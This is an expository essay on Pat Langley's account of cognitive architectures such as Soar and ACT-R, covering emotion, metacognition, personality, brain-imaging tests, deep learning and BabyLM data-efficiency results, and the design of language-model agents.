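Langley suspects that producing emotions is a form of metacognition, or thinking about thinking, because an agent has to inspect a trace of its own earlier thinking to produce an emotion such as disappointment. A player who expected to lose may be unhappy about losing but is not disappointed. Disappointment depends on an earlier expectation that has turned out to be false by the time the emotion arises, and a system that kept only its current beliefs would already have discarded that expectation. He says that Soar had some metacognitive features in 2017 but no built-in structures for recording its mental operations and inspecting them later.

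*A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* makes a similar connection by proposing two new modules for the Common Model. A metacognitive assessment module monitors the other modules and makes quick evaluations, such as how surprising or familiar something is. An emotion module combines these evaluations with information from the body, the senses and working memory to produce a set of numbers, which might represent how pleasant the agent's state is and how aroused it is. These numbers can affect which action the agent selects or which facts it retrieves.

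Langley had excluded theories that describe emotions by such dimensions, calling them "essentially noncognitive". In this design the numbers depend partly on the agent's assessment of its own thinking, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. The design also leaves more complex judgments, such as who caused an event, to ordinary reasoning. It is only a proposal, though. Rosenbloom and his co-authors twice emailed the participants of a 2022 workshop on the subject but could not get them to agree.

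A study presented at the mathematical psychology conference MathPsych (2026) tested several versions of the idea on brain scans. In the simplest version, emotion affected the brain network only through perception. In the others, it acted directly on every module, changed the connections between modules, or did both. None did significantly better than the simplest version. The researchers had assumed that an emotional event in a task would produce an emotional signal in the brain, and they concluded that they needed a more precise way to identify such signals. The result gives little reason to accept or reject the proposal.

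For metacognition in general, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, want no new modules. They treat metacognition as ordinary reasoning that happens to be about the agent's own thinking, and they ask what information it would need in working memory. They propose three additions:

- **The state of each module.** The agent should be able to tell, for example, that a retrieval has failed or that a word feels familiar.
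- **A record of past situations.** An episodic memory would let the agent go back over how it reached a decision.
- **Imagined situations.** The agent's usual knowledge should apply to these, but the agent must not mistake them for reality.

In one of their examples, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item. Its instructor says it needs to do better. The robot retrieves the record of what it did and notices that it kept closing the door only to open it again. It then imagines having just stored one item with others still waiting, and learns not to close the door in that situation. The same kind of record could preserve the failed expectation behind disappointment.

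Laird and colleagues use the robot to illustrate their design and report no experiment with it. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2026 paper by the same four researchers, *Unified, Comprehensive Metacognition within the Common Model of Cognition*, as in press. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) reports that working models remain scarce. It uses ACT-R to study one narrow effect, how people can learn to notice fainter mental states of their own.

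### Personality and the choice of goals

Personality differs between people, stays fairly stable over time and affects behavior in many situations. Langley sees two ways to fit it into an architecture. One uses adjustable settings, such as how long an agent persists with a goal or how readily it revises its beliefs. The other treats a personality as a collection of rules that create goals, each with a priority.

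Two agents with the same two rules can show how the second might work. One rule creates a goal to help when someone is in trouble, and the other creates a goal to earn money when there is a chance to. Both agents are on their way to a paid job when they pass a stranger with a flat tire. The first agent gives helping a priority of 8 and earning a priority of 5, so it stops. The second has the numbers reversed and drives on. If they keep making similar choices, people will call the first agent kind and the second ambitious. The priorities can change with experience, so personalities can slowly change too.

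This account works best for traits that concern what a person wants. "Persistent" and "dogmatic", two of Langley's examples, describe how someone pursues a goal or holds a belief, so the adjustable settings suit them better. A full theory would probably need both approaches. Langley knew of one early attempt at the rule-based approach, a 1999 extension of PRODIGY, and said nobody seemed to have built on it.

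In *Extending ACT-R to Better Support Individual Differences*, Serdiuk and Ritter (2026) lay out a five-to-ten-year research plan to add six modules to ACT-R. Together, the modules would cover stable personal traits, emotional and physical conditions, values and gradual changes in behavior. Serdiuk and Ritter admit the modules would make ACT-R harder to use unless people could switch them off.

Research on goal reasoning, which studies how agents create and manage their own goals, shows that priorities can't always decide between goals. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, imagine an unmanned ship that must protect merchant vessels from pirates. Four attacks begin at once, and the ship can stop only one. The goals of stopping each attack all come from the same duty and have the same priority, so ranking duties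 doesn't help. The ship needs other information, such as how far away each vessel is and how much ransom the pirates would demand for it.

Jones and colleagues simulated the situation 1,000 times with three ways of choosing. The ship could go to the nearest attack, protect the vessel with the highest ransom, or combine the ransom with its chance of arriving in time. The third prevented the most ransom on average. In another scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to base but has lost a sailor overboard. Under a policy that weighed only costs and benefits, the ship sometimes abandoned the sailor after spotting him, which most people would find unacceptable. A goal-generating rule can handle this case if its conditions make the rescue a firm duty once the ship has seen the sailor. It would still need something more to choose among the four attacks.

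The simulations compare ways of making decisions and do not test an architecture. Jones and colleagues consider goal reasoning a promising place to start building an architecture. They also expect an agent to need metacognition to decide how to think about an unfamiliar conflict. This fits Langley's suggestion that personality and metacognition are related.

### A new architecture, or new knowledge?

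We learn more about whether an ability needs a new architecture or just new knowledge when the attempts Langley calls for succeed than when they fail. If someone gets an unchanged architecture to understand stories like John's, knowledge was enough, but if the attempt fails, someone else might still succeed with better knowledge.

The answer also depends on the architecture. Soar already has most of what Laird and colleagues want for metacognition, including an episodic memory and a way to work on imagined situations separately from the real one, so a Soar programmer might mainly need to add knowledge. ACT-R has no separate episodic memory, and its programmers have to devise their own convention for marking imagined situations. For concept formation, the AILEEN experiments show that a separate memory can help Soar, but Mohan and colleagues did not test whether Soar could have learned the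 same concepts without it.

Even a success can be hard to interpret, because rules can imitate many other mechanisms. A programmer could write ordinary ACT-R rules that check the conditions for blackmail one at a time and note which are missing. These rules would count as new knowledge, but they would be slow. If the system considered 20 possible explanations of John's remark, each with five conditions, and needed one 50-millisecond cycle per condition, it would take five seconds. Most readers see the threat sooner. A built-in mechanism that compared all the explanations at once could be much faster. So human reaction times, which Langley leaves to psychologists, may be some of the best evidence on the question he wants AI researchers to answer.

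## Perception, statistical learning and the brain: why the paper set them aside, and later tests

Besides leaving reaction-time evidence to others, Langley passes over perception and movement, gradual statistical learning, and neuroscience. He explains why near the end of his paper, though he grants that these topics had recently drawn attention in AI and cognitive science.

Langley argues that perception and movement are not central to intelligence. Rats, pigeons and cockroaches have sophisticated abilities of both kinds, but he does not consider these animals intelligent. He concludes that a theory of thinking does not need to explain how eyes and muscles work.

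Langley sets aside statistical learning for two reasons. The first is again that people share it with rats, pigeons and insects, which suggests to him that it plays only a minor role in intelligence. The second is that, inside an architecture, it mainly evaluates structures that the system has already created from a few experiences. ACT-R, for example, uses it to estimate how useful a newly merged rule is. A better statistical method might reach the right estimate sooner, but it would not create more rules. Langley therefore considers better statistics unlikely to extend what architectures can do. He adds that they distract from what he regards as AI's central insight, that computers are general symbol processors and not "mere number crunchers".

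Langley argues that neuroscience describes intelligence at a different level. The same program can run on very different computers, so a theory of intelligence need not depend on the brain. He also thinks neuroscientists have learned mostly about perception and action, and can say little about how people represent beliefs and goals, reason with them, or learn as quickly as they do.

### Does it matter what rats can do?

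Langley's argument from animals does not fully support his conclusion. If a cockroach perceives and moves well without being intelligent, those abilities are not sufficient for intelligence, but they could still be necessary. Similarly, the fact that rats remember where they have found food does not show that memory plays a minor role in human thought.

Langley may be asking a narrower question, which is what explains the difference between people and rats. Something that both have to the same degree and use in the same way can't explain it. This argument is better, but it is hard to apply to statistical learning. A person who gradually learns which of two arithmetic rules to trust may be using a mechanism that rats also have, but rats don't have arithmetic rules to use it on. The amount of learning could also matter, even if the mechanism is the same.

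Langley also applies the argument inconsistently. He rejects the common view that emotions are irrational holdovers from an earlier stage of evolution, because he thinks they help control attention. He is judging emotions by what they contribute to human thinking, and he should judge perception and statistical learning the same way. He also counts attaching numbers to symbols among the field's advances, and statistical learning adjusts those numbers.

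### Testing an architecture against brain scans

The argument about levels is stronger, and it resembles a well-known idea from the vision researcher David Marr. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study a mind. For addition, the computational level specifies the problem and what counts as the right answer. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations, such as working column by column and carrying a 1. The implementation level covers the neurons or chips that carry out the steps. A cognitive architecture is mostly a theory of the algorithmic level.

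Hardware can still provide evidence about a program, even if the program could run on different hardware. Two programs may produce the same answers but pass information between their parts differently. If researchers can match those parts to brain regions, they can look for the difference there.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including the three researchers who first proposed the Common Model, tried this in 2021. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe the approach. It maps each of the Common Model's five components to a large brain region: working memory to the prefrontal cortex, for example, and procedural memory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The researchers then describe how activity changes with the equation

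dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y lists the activity of the five regions, and dy/dt is the rate at which it changes. A contains the strengths of the connections between regions. x contains the events of the task, such as a picture appearing on a screen, and C determines how strongly each event drives each region. An architecture determines which regions may influence each other directly, so it constrains A. The researchers fit the equation to the scans once for each proposed pattern of connections and compare the results.

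The rivals had the same five components and belonged to two families:

- **Hubs.** All activity passes through one central component, which is working memory, procedural memory or long-term memory, depending on the version.
- **Hierarchies.** Activity moves in stages from perception to action. The three versions put procedural memory at different stages.

The Common Model is roughly a hub design centered on working memory, with an extra direct connection between perception and action. It fitted the brain data better than its rivals across tasks that included mathematics, language, analogical reasoning, decision-making and judging social situations.

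Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison with 168 people who lay in the scanner with no task, for 28 minutes each over two days. The Common Model again did best. The researchers take this as a sign that one general structure drives the brain both at rest and during tasks. But the result also makes the earlier one harder to interpret. If the same connections fit a brain at rest, the earlier fit may partly reflect the brain's permanent wiring rather than how people think through a problem.

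Another limit, which the method's users acknowledge, is that it can only rank architectures that someone has proposed. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, therefore inferred a network of causal connections from the same task data without starting from an architecture. They found that the network shared many connections with the Common Model.

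This work answers part of Langley's objection. Brain data can help researchers choose between theories of how the parts of a mind are connected, even when, as *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* stresses, the theory is purely functional and researchers matched its components to brain regions only afterwards. But the equation reduces each region to a level of activity, so it can't show whether working memory contains symbols or how people represent what John thinks his boss wants. Langley finds neuroscience unhelpful on those questions. The architecture that did best also came out of decades of functional research, which he says is where the insights come from.

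### The boom that the paper does not name

Langley wrote during a boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He never mentions it by name, but two of his exclusions, perception and gradual statistical learning, cover much of what excited other AI researchers at the time. Deep learning is a form of gradual statistical learning, and some of its best-known early successes were in perception.

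Langley's warning that AI might produce only "idiot savants" is about studying one ability at a time, whatever the method. His prediction about statistics covers only what better statistical techniques would do for cognitive architectures. He makes no forecast about what neural networks might achieve on their own, so a language model that passes a hard exam doesn't refute the prediction.

A more relevant test is whether statistical learning can give an architecture new structures as well as evaluate old ones. Yuan and colleagues (2025) had language models write production rules for Soar from plain-language descriptions, with a success rate of over 86 percent on their benchmark tasks, so the rules themselves came from a product of statistical learning. Langley could reply that Soar's own learning has not improved, since an outside program did the work that a human programmer used to do. That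 reply preserves the prediction in its strict sense but makes it less interesting, because the agent can do more either way.

In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues consider training a transformer inside an architecture such as Soar, in real time, on the agent's own experiences. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind most language models, and developers usually train them in advance on a large, existing body of text. Training one inside Soar is so far only a proposal, but it would test Langley's prediction more directly. If it gave Soar abilities it otherwise lacks, the prediction would be wrong even in the strict sense.

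### Langley's standard for learning

Langley has been more direct elsewhere. In 2011 he organized a symposium on "cognitive systems", which opened with a discussion of why AI research had gone astray, according to *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011), a blog post from EIS, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In a 2012 essay, *The Cognitive Systems Paradigm*, he claimed that AI began with the goal of understanding the mind and that "mainstream AI has largely abandoned this goal" (quoted in Nirenburg and Clark, *Editorial Introduction to the Special Articles in the Winter Issue*, 2017). He wanted a new name for the research that still pursued that goal.

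Langley made his complaint about learning a decade later, in *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning* (Langley, 2022). He challenged AI researchers to build systems that learn as people do, using mathematics and driving as examples. He identified seven characteristics of human learning that he thought would offer a better route to expertise than "statistical induction over massive training sets". His abstract for a workshop later that year lists six.

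Language models are an interesting test case because they learn in two ways. Training slowly adjusts the numbers in the network. After training, the model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. The table shows how each kind of learning fits Langley's six features, based largely on what Griffiths and colleagues report about such networks.

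| Langley's feature of human learning | Training on text | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| It produces separate mental structures | Partly: researchers have found components that a network reuses across tasks | Partly: they can extract what a model learned from a few examples and insert it elsewhere |
| The learner combines these structures as needed | Yes, with lapses | Yes, with lapses |
| It acquires one structure at a time | No | It can |
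| It handles one experience at a time, while performing | No, training comes first | Yes |
| Existing knowledge guides it | Very little at the start | Yes |
| Each structure takes only a few examples | No | Often |

In-context learning does surprisingly well, but it doesn't change the network's weights. The model therefore loses what it has learned once the examples are gone, whereas a person who learns a new card game still knows it the next day.

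Langley names four systems that he thinks meet his standard, including PRODIGY and Cobweb, a 1987 program that sorts cases into a hierarchy of categories described by probabilities. He evidently objects to learning slowly from huge amounts of data, not to statistics as such.

### Do neural networks weaken the case for symbols?

One of the shared assumptions Langley lists is that memories consist of symbolic structures. For decades, one of the best arguments for this was that people can recombine ideas. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that stores symbols for the animals and for chasing has this ability automatically. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time lacked it.

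Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks have undermined this argument and two others, which rest on people's ability to produce endlessly new sentences and to learn from few examples. About 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Later models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such networks still make odd mistakes. For example, a change in capitalization or tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. But people are not perfectly systematic either, and both people and language models judge the logic of an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

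Griffiths and colleagues draw a limited conclusion. They think symbols still matter at Marr's computational level, because language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems and the networks learn by approximating them. At the algorithmic level, where Langley's architectures make their claims, they say that behavior alone is no longer enough evidence that people use symbols. A network that behaves as if it had symbols doesn't show that people lack them, and it may even have built something like symbols internally. But an advocate of ACT-R or Soar now needs other evidence, such as the pattern of people's errors and reaction times.

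Creativity raises the same issue. Suppose a neural network proves a difficult theorem by inventing a new construction. That is much closer to thinking of coloring a plain checkerboard than to recalling the word "blue". The proof wouldn't show how the network found the construction, so it couldn't settle whether creativity is guided search. But it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that statistical learning can only play a minor role in intelligence, unless one denies that finding such a proof takes intelligence.

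### How much data a mind needs

Langley has a reply to all this. A machine's ability is not an explanation of human thought, and people learn from far less data.

The first half of the reply is right as far as it goes, since a pocket calculator adds correctly but doesn't show how children add. Griffiths and colleagues accept this point, since they ask for models that predict human behavior in detail. But the reply suits Langley's 2017 paper less well than his other work, because in that paper he concentrates on building intelligent agents, and ability matters a great deal for that purpose.

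The half about data is easier to check. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to close this gap, began in 2023. Its fourth round, described by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), keeps the earlier limits: one main track is for models trained on under 100 million words and another is for under 10 million.

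The results depend heavily on what one tests. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares the organizers' baseline, a small GPT-2, with several new models. The strongest of these, SubSegDeBERTa, learns how to split words into parts as it trains. Both had the larger budget of words:

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
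| EWoK | Use basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Entity tracking | Know what is in each box after several moves | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The models learn a good deal of grammar but very little about the world. In September 2026 the best score in the 100-million-word track on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, was 59.5, from the model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that some entries in the previous round matched a 70-billion-parameter model on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but that none reached human scores on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks.

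An award-winning paper from that round comes closer to the problem of John and his boss. Askari and colleagues tested whether small models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being relevant and saying enough. Listeners rely on these rules to work out what a speaker means but doesn't say. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children, though larger scale helped. To understand John's remark, the reader must also keep track of what he believes about his boss and her husband.

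So Langley is right about the data. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the challenge's models by giving them examples in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not learn from prompts reliably. They cite earlier research in which the components needed for in-context learning developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Learning quickly from a few examples is what looks most human in language models, but it seems to depend, at least with ordinary training, on a vast amount of slow learning first.

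This supports Langley's claim about people but weakens his claim about statistics. In his account, a system creates structures from a few experiences, and statistical learning then tunes them. In language models, slow statistical learning comes first and makes the fast learning possible. Evolution might have played a similar part in humans by giving babies a head start that no network has, but this is speculation.

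Counting only words may also overstate how efficiently children learn, since they spend years looking at things, handling them and talking to people. If what they see and do partly explains why they need so few words, perception is less peripheral to intelligence than Langley thinks. BabyLM has a track for models that learn from images as well as text, but its results are not yet good evidence either way. In 2024 no entry beat the organizers' baselines, and in 2025 the only entry scored below both of them. The organizers suspect that the image data they supplied held the models back.

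### Old designs in new agents

Developers now often build language models into agents, programs that repeatedly call a model to choose an action and then carry it out. Building agents raises many of the questions that cognitive architectures were meant to answer, such as what to keep in short-term memory and when to drop a plan. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that developers can base their designs on existing cognitive models, which specify what processes are needed and how they should interact. A language model then carries out each process, so a theory made for one narrow experiment can apply much more widely.

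Wray, Kirk and Laird make a similar case in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, which Soar's publications page lists under 2025. They collect designs that recurred in AI architectures before transformers and look for them in systems built on language models. The recognize-act cycle is easy to find in these systems. An agent reads its current situation, chooses an action, carries it out, adds the result to its text and starts again. Many such agents would still be software architectures by Langley's criteria, because their developers can connect almost any parts they like.

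Wray and his co-authors also use the patterns to predict what today's agents lack. Such a prediction might start from chunking, which spares Soar from repeating its reasoning. A language-model agent that has solved a problem in its prompt normally has to solve it again the next time, unless its developers have given it a way to save and retrieve the answer.
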